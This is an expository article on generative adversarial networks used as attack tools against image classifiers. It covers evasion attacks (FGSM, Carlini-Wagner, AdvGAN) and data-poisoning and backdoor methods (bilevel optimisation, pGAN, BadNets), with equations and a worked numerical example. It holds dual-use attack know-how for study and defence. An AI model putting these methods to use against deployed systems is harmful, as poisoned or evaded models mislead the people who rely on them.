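# Generative adversarial networks as attack tools: evasion and poisoning of machine-learning models

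## Background: generative adversarial networks, evasion and poisoning

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces new examples, such as images of faces. The discriminator learns to tell those examples from real ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's output. GANs were built to produce realistic data, but from 2017 onwards some researchers also trained the generator to produce data that makes another machine-learning model fail.

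The model under attack is called the victim model, and it is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a trained victim model an input that causes it to make an error. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds harmful examples to the model's training data. Both attacks are older than GANs and work without them. A GAN's generator mainly adds speed, which mattered because of the computation the older methods require.

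### How a classifier learns, and how an attacker uses its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel intensities $x$ and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The logits also depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, often millions of weights, which are set during training.

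Classifiers are usually trained using the cross-entropy loss, which measures error as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. If that probability is 99%, the loss is 0.01; if it is 1%, the loss is 4.6. We write this loss as $J(\theta, x, y)$. The training algorithm computes the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the training data until the loss stops falling.

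An attacker can do the same calculation with the roles exchanged: hold the weights fixed and differentiate $J$ with respect to $x$. Now there is one slope per pixel, and its sign shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. Raise the loss far enough and the model makes an error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds to the input the change

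$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. The sign function keeps the direction of each slope but not its size, so every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. $x + \eta$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it.

Their simplest case was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and uses the sum to choose between two classes. Trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits, it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. Under attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%, although people can still read the digits. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, so more pixels produce a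 larger shift even if each pixel changes by the same amount. For example, in a hypothetical model with 784 pixels (the size of an MNIST image), an average weight of 0.05 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sum shifts by 3.9, enough to lower the model's confidence in the right answer from 95% to 27%.

Neural networks are not linear in this way, yet FGSM works on them too. At the same budget of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but this explanation is disputed. If it were right, a network's output should not bend at all between an image and its adversarial version, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the output bends more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. In *Towards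 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), however, Carlini and Wagner measured the logit of the attacker's chosen class along the same kind of path and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a line made of many short pieces may still be nearly straight.

FGSM takes a single step and spends the whole budget on nearly every pixel. Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model output a chosen wrong class $t$. Their attack minimises

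$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

with all pixels kept in their valid range. The first part measures the size of the change. The function $f$ reaches zero when the model outputs $t$, and the most effective version they found compares logits:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\right),$$

which is the distance by which the target's logit $Z_t$ trails the highest of the others. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two parts. If $c$ is too small the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large the change is bigger than it needs to be, so the attacker has to search for $c$ and rerun the optimisation at each value. When they compared versions of $f$, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. That overstates the necessary cost, because by their own account 1,000 steps per round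 usually come close to the optimum. But the attack found an adversarial example for every image, even on networks protected by defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### Attack types and levels of access

The definitions used here come from the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens during deployment, when the model is in use. The attacker modifies an input so that it stays close to the original but changes the model's prediction. Researchers demonstrated evasion against spam filters in 2004. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls a subset of the training examples by inserting new ones or modifying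 existing ones. The first known poisoning attack, from 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms.

Poisoning attacks have different goals. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, which makes it fairly easy to notice from ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small square of white pixels, while the model behaves normally on everything else. The attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later add it to an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control over both the training data and the model's input. BadNets (2017), which they name as the first backdoor attack, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels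 to the attacker's chosen class.

The taxonomy also classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs, which can be confidence scores or, in the harder case for the attacker, only labels. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

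FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack are white-box methods because both compute gradients inside the victim model. An attacker without that access can train a surrogate model and develop the attack on it. Attacks developed this way often work against the victim model too, a tendency called transferability. White-box access is a strong assumption, which Vassilev and colleagues defend mainly as a way to test systems against the worst case.

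### Why optimal poisoning is expensive

An evasion attacker needs to know how a fixed model responds to a changed input. A poisoner needs to know how the finished model would differ if one training example were different, and that is a much longer calculation. In its simplest form the best poisoning point $x_p$, with label $y_p$, solves

$$\max_{x_p} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(D_{\text{train}} \cup \{(x_p, y_p)\}, \theta\big).$$

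The right-hand part is ordinary training on the genuine data plus the poisoning point. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of the point that maximises the trained model's loss on a separate dataset, $D_{\text{val}}$. This is called bilevel optimisation because one optimisation is nested inside the other. Each time the attacker adjusts $x_p$, the inner solution $\theta^*$ also changes, so in principle the model must be retrained.

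Early attacks got around this by replacing the inner problem with the equations that hold at its solution. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), this had worked only for learning algorithms with convex objectives, where any lowest point in a neighbourhood is the lowest overall. Neural networks' objectives are not convex. The paper's method runs a limited number of training steps, then traces them backwards to find the effect of the poisoning point.

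The back-gradient shortcut helped less than the title of its paper suggests. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the only neural network used in the experiments had a single layer. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) adds that computing the exact gradient requires training the whole model, which can be intractable for deep networks, and that tracing the steps backwards can also be prohibitive when there are very many parameters. The method also generates only one poisoning point at a time.

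### The generative adversarial network

The GAN dates from the same year as FGSM and shares a first author with it, but it had a peaceful purpose. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a network that could produce new data resembling a given collection. Their generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, called noise, and turns it into an example $G(z)$. Their discriminator $D$ takes an example and outputs the probability that it came from the genuine data. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

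$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over genuine examples in the first term and over random draws of noise in the second. The first term is high when $D$ classifies genuine examples as genuine, and the second is high when it classifies generated ones as generated. Training the discriminator raises the sum, while training the generator lowers it. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing examples to which $D$ gives a high probability of being genuine. In practice, training alternates between the two, with one or more updates of $D$ for each update of $G$.

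For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $D(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of genuine examples and $p_g$ is the distribution of generated ones. An example three times as likely under the genuine distribution as under the generator's therefore gets 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best discriminator, the objective reaches its minimum only when the generator reproduces the genuine distribution ($p_g = p_{\text{data}}$), and $D$ then outputs one half everywhere.

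The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and training is less reliable in practice. Early on, $D$ rejects generated examples with such high confidence that the second term is nearly flat and $G$ gets almost no gradient. The usual fix is to have $G$ maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If $G$ trains too long between updates of $D$, it can also map many different noise inputs to the same output.

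The generator learns about the data only from gradients passed back through the discriminator, not by comparing its output directly with real examples. This is why both networks must be differentiable, as the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out. A differentiable victim model can pass back gradients in the same way.

Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the user control over what comes out. They fed an extra input $y$, such as a class label, to both networks:

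$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z|y)))].$$

The generator now learns what examples of class $y$ look like, and the discriminator learns to recognise genuine examples of that class. Trained on MNIST, the network produced the digit specified by the label. It scored well below the unconditional GAN on the likelihood estimate then in use (132 against 225, where higher is better), and Mirza and Osindero presented the result as a proof of concept. The label is particularly important to a poisoner because a training example for a classifier needs a label as well as an image.

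### A trained generator in place of a search

FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack start again for every input. Even after 200,000 gradient steps on one image, nothing learned about the victim model carries over to the next. A network can store that information in its weights. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained one to turn an ordinary image into an adversarial one, with several MNIST classifiers and a large image classifier, Inception ResNet v2, as victims. After training, each further example takes one pass through the network. This fits what NIST's glossary calls a functional attack, which is optimised over a set of data instead of one data point at a time.

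Whether training a generator saves time depends on how many examples the attacker needs. Suppose that training the generator takes time $T$, generating an example takes $g$, and finding one by search takes $s$. If $s$ is larger than $g$, the generator saves time once the attacker needs more than $T/(s-g)$ examples. That number can be modest if the search takes thousands of steps per image. FGSM needs only a single gradient per image, so the generator may never save time over it. Even then, the generator has the advantage of needing no gradient from the victim model at the time of the attack, so an attacker who had access to the model only during training can still produce examples.

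*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that each of Baluja and Fischer's networks can cause misclassification into only one class, so an attacker who wants a choice of wrong classes has to train a network for each. Their design also had no discriminator. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced AdvGAN, which has one. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) credits AdvGAN with avoiding the computation that step-by-step optimisation requires, but says it changes images too much.

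The case for a generator was stronger in poisoning, where the search for poisoned examples was so slow. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017) used the idea of the GAN to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to output poisoned examples. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this was up to 239 times as fast as the direct gradient method but did somewhat less damage, with an accuracy degradation of 83.4% against 91.1%. That comparison is with the methods of 2017, and the search has since come to need less computation. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes bilevel attacks that work on realistic networks, and a targeted attack on models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes. Saving computation is therefore probably a weaker reason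 for using a generator now than it was then, though *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still gives it as the reason.

Two more systems from these years used a GAN for attack. MalGAN alters the features of malicious programs so that a detector classifies them as harmless, and pGAN generates poisoning points.

### Chronology, 2014–2019

| Date | Name |
| --- | --- |
| June 2014 | Generative adversarial network |
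| November 2014 | Conditional GAN |
| December 2014 | Fast gradient sign method |
| August 2016 | Carlini-Wagner attack |
| 2017 | MalGAN |
| 2017 | BadNets |
| March 2017 | Adversarial Transformation Networks |
| March 2017 | Generative poisoning attack |
| August 2017 | Back-gradient poisoning |
| January 2018 | AdvGAN |
| 2019 | pGAN |

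## One objective for two attacks, with a worked example

A generator built for evasion and a generator built for poisoning minimise a loss of the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

The attack term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the victim model does worse. The realism term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$, which usually comes from a discriminator, falls as the generator's output becomes harder to tell from genuine data. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts relative to the attack. At $\lambda = 0$ the generator is trained only on the attack term, and as $\lambda$ grows the training becomes more like that of an ordinary GAN.

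Published systems weight the terms differently. AdvGAN, from *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a separately weighted penalty on the size of the change. pGAN, from *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019), multiplies the realism term by $\alpha$ and the attack term by $1-\alpha$, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

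The two attacks differ inside the attack term. In evasion the victim model has finished training, so its parameters $\theta$ are constants:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(\theta, G(x), y)\big].$$

$G(x)$ is the altered version of a genuine input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $J$ is the victim model's loss on it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class $t$ uses $+J(\theta, G(x), t)$ instead.

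In poisoning the parameters are themselves a result of what the generator produces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -L\big(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*(G)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(G) = \arg\min_\theta L\big(D_{\text{train}} \cup D_G, \theta\big).$$

$D_G$ is the generator's output with labels attached. The poisoning objective is the bilevel problem from the background section, with a generator in place of the single poisoning point. Unlike an evasion generator, which raises the victim's loss on the examples it generates, a poisoning generator raises that loss on $D_{\text{val}}$, which contains only genuine examples.

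*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) had already put the two attacks into one framework, though for individual points instead of generators. The attacker uses gradient ascent to maximise an objective over the permitted changes to a point, repeatedly moving the point to increase the objective and then bringing it back within the permitted range. The procedure is the same for evasion and poisoning except for how the gradient is calculated.

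Evasion can also be formulated as a nested problem. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) treats evasion through a surrogate model as a bilevel problem, in which an inner level adapts the perturbation and the surrogate's weights together and an outer level learns where the perturbation should start. This nesting is meant to improve transferability, and an evasion attack is always well defined without it, whereas removing the nesting from a poisoning attack changes the problem being solved.

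### Why the gradient must pass through training

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how a small change in its output would change the attack term. In evasion, the input gradient that FGSM uses provides this information, and the attacker backpropagates it to the generator's weights.

The same calculation gives a poisoner nothing. If $\theta$ stays fixed, moving a poisoning point has no effect at all on the loss over $D_{\text{val}}$, because the point is not in $D_{\text{val}}$. Its whole influence comes through the weights that training produces:

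$$\nabla_{x_p} L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*).$$

The last factor is the ordinary training gradient. The difficulty is $\partial\theta^*/\partial x_p$, the effect of the point's position on the finished model. Demontis and colleagues obtain it as the early poisoning attacks did, from the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero where training stops. When the poisoning point moves, the weights must shift so that this gradient stays zero, and differentiating that condition gives

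$$\left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} = -\big(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the poisoned training set. The first bracket measures how the point's pull on the weights changes as the point moves. The second, the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, measures how far the weights give way to a pull. That matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights has a matrix with a trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training has actually reached a point of zero gradient and that the matrix has an inverse, and for a deep network neither is certain.

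Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out another difficulty in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning. Both levels of the problem use data from the same distribution, so the attacker is looking for training data that makes a model worse at the same task that the rest of the training data makes it better at.

### Shortcuts

Every practical method avoids training a model to completion each time the generator changes. The simplest method alternates between updating the classifier and the generator, as in an ordinary GAN. The classifier takes one or a few training steps on data that includes the generator's current output, and then the generator takes a step against the updated classifier.

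Even a single training step is awkward to differentiate. If the classifier takes a step of size $\gamma$ on a poisoning point, its new weights are $\theta' = \theta - \gamma\nabla_\theta J(\theta, x_p, y_p)$, so the effect of the point on those weights is a second derivative, $-\gamma\,\partial^2 J/\partial\theta\,\partial x_p$. The direct method in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* estimated the effect on the loss by changing each input value slightly and measuring again, which takes 784 measurements per revision for an MNIST image. The paper's generator avoids these measurements by training on the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the genuine inputs, weighted according to whether the latest poison did more damage than the previous batch. The paper describes this as calculating the second derivative implicitly, which seems to overstate what the method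 does. The gradient describes what would happen if the genuine inputs changed, but the attacker is changing the poison, and only the weighting reflects the damage the poison did.

Alternation can also fail outright. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a generator $g$ that adds a small change to every image in a training set, and found that with plain alternating updates neither network converged. Their remedy was the pseudo-update. They first train a classifier from random weights on the altered data, recording the weights $\theta_i$ and the batch of images at every step. Then they go back through the record. At each step they calculate where the classifier would go next if it trained on the generator's present output,

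$$\theta'_i = \theta_i - \gamma\nabla_\theta J(\theta_i, x + g(x), y),$$

and adjust the generator to raise the loss of $\theta'_i$ on the unaltered images. The classifier never takes this step, which exists only so that the generator has something to differentiate through. The procedure then starts again with a fresh classifier, 500 times in their experiments. A second version saves memory by updating a copy of the generator while the classifier trains, so that no record is necessary.

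The gradient in this scheme passes through training, but only one step at a time, so it leaves out how an altered image at one step affects all the later ones. Back-gradient optimisation traces these effects through more steps, but takes more computation. Cinà and colleagues describe another approximation for methods that optimise poisoning points directly, without a generator. These methods can choose points whose training gradient is aligned with the gradient of the attacker's own loss, so that ordinary training on them also serves the attacker.

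pGAN does not differentiate through training at all. Its generator raises the classifier's current loss on the generated points themselves, given the labels that the attacker attached to them. For that one step the calculation is the same as in evasion. What makes it poisoning is that the classifier then trains on the generated points, usually for several steps to each step of the generator, so the generator is always working against a model that has already learned from its earlier output.

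The loss on the generated points is therefore a stand-in for the loss on genuine data. This is reasonable to the extent that points with a high loss change the weights a lot, but those changes need not be harmful. The model may learn the generated points and still perform as well as before on genuine data. Muñoz-González and colleagues themselves describe pGAN without its realism term as a suboptimal approximation to the bilevel attacks.

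### What the realism term compares

"Realistic" means something different in each attack. In evasion, the altered input should still look like what it was before the change, so an altered picture of a stop sign should pass for a picture of a stop sign. The attacker can compare it with the original input, for example by capping the size of the change, or with other genuine examples of its class. AdvGAN does both. Its discriminator compares the altered image with real images from the original class, and its size penalty starts once the change exceeds a set bound.

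In poisoning, each training example's input has to match its label. pGAN's discriminator therefore compares the generated points with genuine data of the label they carry. If the attacker labels a point as a 5, it must look like a 5, whatever image or noise it came from. When the attacker alters existing training images and keeps their labels, an image that still resembles the original also resembles its labelled class. Feng and colleagues altered images this way, capping the change to each pixel and using no discriminator.

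Neither attack can work if the realism term is fully optimized, because a generator that reproduced the genuine distribution exactly, as an ordinary GAN's generator ideally does, would do no harm. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore expect their discriminator to stay more than 50% accurate, and note that its accuracy cannot be used to decide when to stop training.

### A worked example

A classifier with one input feature shows how the same generator output can have opposite effects. Suppose that classes A and B are equally common and that their inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of −2 for A and +2 for B. The classifier computes the mean of its training examples in each class and puts its boundary midway between them, labeling anything below the boundary A and anything above it B. With clean training data the boundary is at 0, and the classifier mislabels 2.28%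 of inputs, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than two standard deviations from the mean on one side.

The attacker can easily evade the classifier by moving a B point from 1.5 to −0.1, where the classifier labels it A. The new position is 2.1 standard deviations below B's mean, which is unusual but not suspicious, since 1.8% of genuine B points lie at least that far down. With a perturbation budget of 1.6, the attacker could push the 34% of B points that lie below 1.6 across the boundary.

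Now suppose that points at −0.1 enter the training data with their correct label and come to form 20% of class B's examples, or 10% of the whole training set if the classes are equal in size. The mean of B's training examples falls to

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-0.1) = 1.58,$$

and the boundary moves to $(-2 + 1.58)/2 = -0.21$. The classifier now labels −0.1 correctly. Average error has risen slightly, to 2.5%, but for the input that the attacker made, the retraining acted as a defence.

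Suppose instead that the same points carry the label that the fooled classifier gave them, as could happen in a system that trains on its own predictions. They now make up 20% of class A and raise its training mean to −1.62, which moves the boundary the other way, to +0.19. The error on B rises from 2.3% to 3.5%. Later evasion also gets easier, since a budget of 1.6 is now enough for 42% of B points.

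An attacker who cares only about damage would instead put the points at −8 with the label B. This lowers B's training mean to 0 and the boundary to −1, so the classifier mislabels 16% of class A and average error reaches 8%. But −8 is ten standard deviations from the mean of the genuine B data. The density of that data at −8 is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of its peak, compared with 11% at −0.1, so even a crude outlier check would find these points.

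| Poisoning points (20% of the class whose label they carry) | Boundary | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| At −0.1, labelled B | −0.21 | 3.7% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| At −0.1, labelled A | +0.19 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| At −2, labelled B | −0.40 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| At −8, labelled B | −1.00 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

A single generator could have produced every point in the table. Its output can be an evasion attack, a partial defence or a poisoning attack, depending on when the model receives it and with what label.

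The example also shows the two links in the poisoner's gradient. Moving all the B-labelled points one unit to the left lowers B's training mean by 0.2 and the boundary by 0.1, and the change in the boundary then affects the error. If the boundary were held fixed, moving the points would have no effect on the error. pGAN's stand-in gives the right direction for points labelled B, since both the loss on them and the true damage rise as they move left. It is less reliable for predicting the amount of damage. The original classifier gets all the points at −0.1 wrong if they are labelled B and all of them right if they are labelled A, yet after retraining the average error is 2.5% in both cases.

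Keeping points realistic limits the poisoner much more than the evader. An evader only has to get a B point past 0, which is two standard deviations from B's mean. If the poisoner accepts the same limit and puts B-labelled points at 0, average error rises only to 2.5%, and even if such points made up half of class B's training data, it would reach 3.7%. The increase is small partly because the boundary started where error is lowest. Near that position, the added error grows roughly with the square of the shift, so small shifts add very little. To do serious harm, the poisoner has to move the boundary a long way, which requires points far outside the normal range when they make up only 20% of one class.

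However, the evader's 34% applies only to inputs that the attacker can alter, while the poisoner's 8% applies to everyone's inputs.

### Which lessons depend on the simple classifier

The lesson least likely to hold for other classifiers is that distant points do the most harm. It holds here because the classifier uses means, and more distant points shift a mean further. If the classifier used medians instead, and 20% of class B's data were still poisoned, points at −8 would do as much damage as points at −0.1. In both cases, the boundary would be at −0.16 and the average error would be 2.4%.

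Logistic regression behaves more like the version with means. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested pGAN on two slightly overlapping, normally distributed classes with two features. Without a realism term, the generator put its points far from the genuine data with the same label, and the attack was very effective. Adding the term moved the points closer to the genuine data, where they had very little effect. They attribute this to a stable classifier and an easy problem, and warn that the result would be significantly different for a non-linear classifier.

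An attacker poisoning a linear classifier may not need the extreme points. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, also began with two normally distributed classes, where the bilevel optimum lay in a far corner of the plot. They then tried a rule that needs much less computation, which does not use the victim model and puts the poison where the other class is densest. In the one-input example, this means adding points at −2 labelled B, which raises the error to 3.1%, well short of 8%. But the rule did about as well as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes better, against linear classifiers trained on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

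An exact solution of the bilevel problem could not do worse than a rule of thumb on the bilevel objective, so the bilevel methods were probably stopping at poor solutions. Limits on pixel values must also have mattered, because an image has no equivalent of −8. A poisoner's discriminator needs the label as an input because a point at −2 is ordinary when its label is ignored, but four standard deviations from the mean of class B.

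The lesson about labels should also hold for larger models, but the effect should be weaker. A classifier with one boundary has to move all of it to fit a few poisoned points, while a deep network can often adjust its boundary only near those points. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* notes that deep networks can memorise poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on ordinary ones.

The defence in the example is limited for the same reason. Moving the boundary made evasion with a budget of 1.6 harder from B (27% of points instead of 34%) and easier from A (42%). If the defender added correctly labelled adversarial examples from both classes in equal numbers, the shifts would cancel, the boundary would return to 0, and the classifier would mislabel −0.1 again. A single threshold cannot benefit from balanced adversarial training, but a network has more freedom to bend its boundary around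 both kinds of example.

Realism may also restrict a poisoner much less when the input has thousands of dimensions than when it has only one, because a single input leaves no room to hide a signal. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, no pixel of a CIFAR-10 training image changed by more than 0.032, or about 8 levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. A classifier trained on the altered images got 28.77% of clean test images right, compared with 77.28% for one trained on the originals. The added noise in effect encoded each image's label. When the experimenters gave the classifier only the noise, it still recovered the true label between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. It had learned the noise instead of the objects, and clean test images don't contain that noise.

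That result depends on altering the entire training set, which few attackers could do. Feng and colleagues instead had in mind an organisation that wants to publish its data without letting others build a good model from it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues think it is very demanding to assume that an attacker controls so much of the data, and in 2022 they considered it still unclear whether this general kind of poisoning could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

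## Evasion with access to the victim model

AdvGAN applies the shared objective to images. Its generator $G$ takes an ordinary image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same dimensions, which the attacker adds to the image. During training, the sum $x + G(x)$ goes to a discriminator and to the victim model, and gradients from both pass back to the generator. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* gives the full loss as

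$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the attacker chooses. The GAN term is the usual GAN objective with altered images in place of generated ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(x + G(x)))].$$

The experiments used a version that replaces the logarithms with squared errors, because it trains more stably.

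The attack term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the victim's loss on the altered image, with the attacker's chosen class $t$ as the correct label. In practice, AdvGAN uses the logit gap from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which falls to zero and stops affecting the generator as soon as the logit for $t$ is the largest. Only the other two terms then determine how the image changes, so altered images can end up barely past the victim's decision boundary, where a slightly different model may still classify them correctly.

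The hinge term limits the size of the change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

The hinge term is zero until the perturbation's Euclidean length, $\|G(x)\|_2$, exceeds $c$, a bound set by the attacker, and then grows with the excess. The experiments, however, limit the change to each pixel, to 0.3 for MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and to 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4. Turning about 71 black pixels fully white gives the same length but breaks the per-pixel limit, so the hinge term cannot enforce that limit. *NODE-AdvGAN*, whose generator is a later version of this one, enforces it by clipping the generator's output.

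The generator takes only the image as input, and the target class is fixed in the loss. An attacker who wants to be able to target different wrong classes therefore needs a separate generator for each, as with Baluja and Fischer's networks.

### Access only during training

The attacker needs the victim's architecture and weights while the generator trains, to compute the gradient of the attack term. The trained generator requires only the image, so the attacker can continue even after losing access to the model. The AdvGAN paper calls this semi-whitebox access.

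The generator is trained to fool one particular set of weights, so it may stop working if the owner retrains the model. An attacker without access to the model cannot train the generator again.

The same arrangement makes the generator fast. AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for the Carlini-Wagner attack. These times exclude training, which the paper acknowledges takes extra time, and Carlini-Wagner is a slow attack to compare against. *NODE-AdvGAN* timed AdvGAN against faster attacks, including I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps and keeps the total change within the budget. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds, FGSM took 2.6 seconds and a ten-step I-FGSM took 17.1 seconds.

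Training the generator takes much longer than the seventeen seconds it saves. In those experiments it trained for 150 passes over 50,000 images, which requires 7.5 million gradients from the victim. With that many gradients, a ten-step search could attack 750,000 images, or 75 times the number in CIFAR-10's test set. For most attackers with full access, speed alone is a weak reason to train a generator. Speed could matter more in adversarial training, a use the AdvGAN paper proposes, because it continually needs new examples. But adversarial training keeps changing the victim's weights, so the generator would have to keep training too.

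### What the discriminator adds

One experiment on MNIST removed or replaced parts of the loss while keeping the per-pixel cap at 0.3. The full loss gave an attack success rate of 98.3%. Removing the GAN term lowered the rate to 91.1%. Replacing both the GAN and hinge terms with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length, which made the loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's, gave a rate of 86.2%.

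The hinge probably did better than the plain penalty because a plain penalty shrinks every perturbation, even one that is already small enough. The benefit of the GAN term is harder to explain, because a discriminator rewards images that look genuine, which should restrict the attack and lower its success. *NODE-AdvGAN* found this kind of trade-off on CIFAR-10, where giving the attack term more weight raised success but made the images less like the originals.

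The AdvGAN paper suggests that its examples may succeed because they lie closer to real images. That might help against a defence that looks for unnatural inputs, but the victim in this experiment had no defence. The discriminator may instead have made training more stable. The three losses also may not have been equally well tuned, since the paper prints the two reduced losses without weights. A single comparison on MNIST cannot show which explanation is right.

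The paper also reports a test of whether the altered images looked real to people. The attack altered each of 100 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set to make Inception v3, a large image classifier, output a random wrong class, and it succeeded on all 100. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of original and altered images for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. Across 500 choices, they picked the altered image 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

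This shows that the changes were hard to see, but not that the discriminator made them so. No pixel could change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two to three levels out of 255. Many other attacks would also be hard to notice at that limit, and the study did not include any for comparison. The paper reports no such test on MNIST, where the limit was 30 times as large.

### Tests against defended models

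The AdvGAN paper's abstract claims a high attack success rate under state-of-the-art defences. The defences tested were three versions of adversarial training, in which the victim was trained on FGSM examples, on FGSM examples plus examples made against other models, or on examples from an iterative attack. Across five network architectures, AdvGAN's success rate against the defended models ranged from 5.6% to 29.5%.

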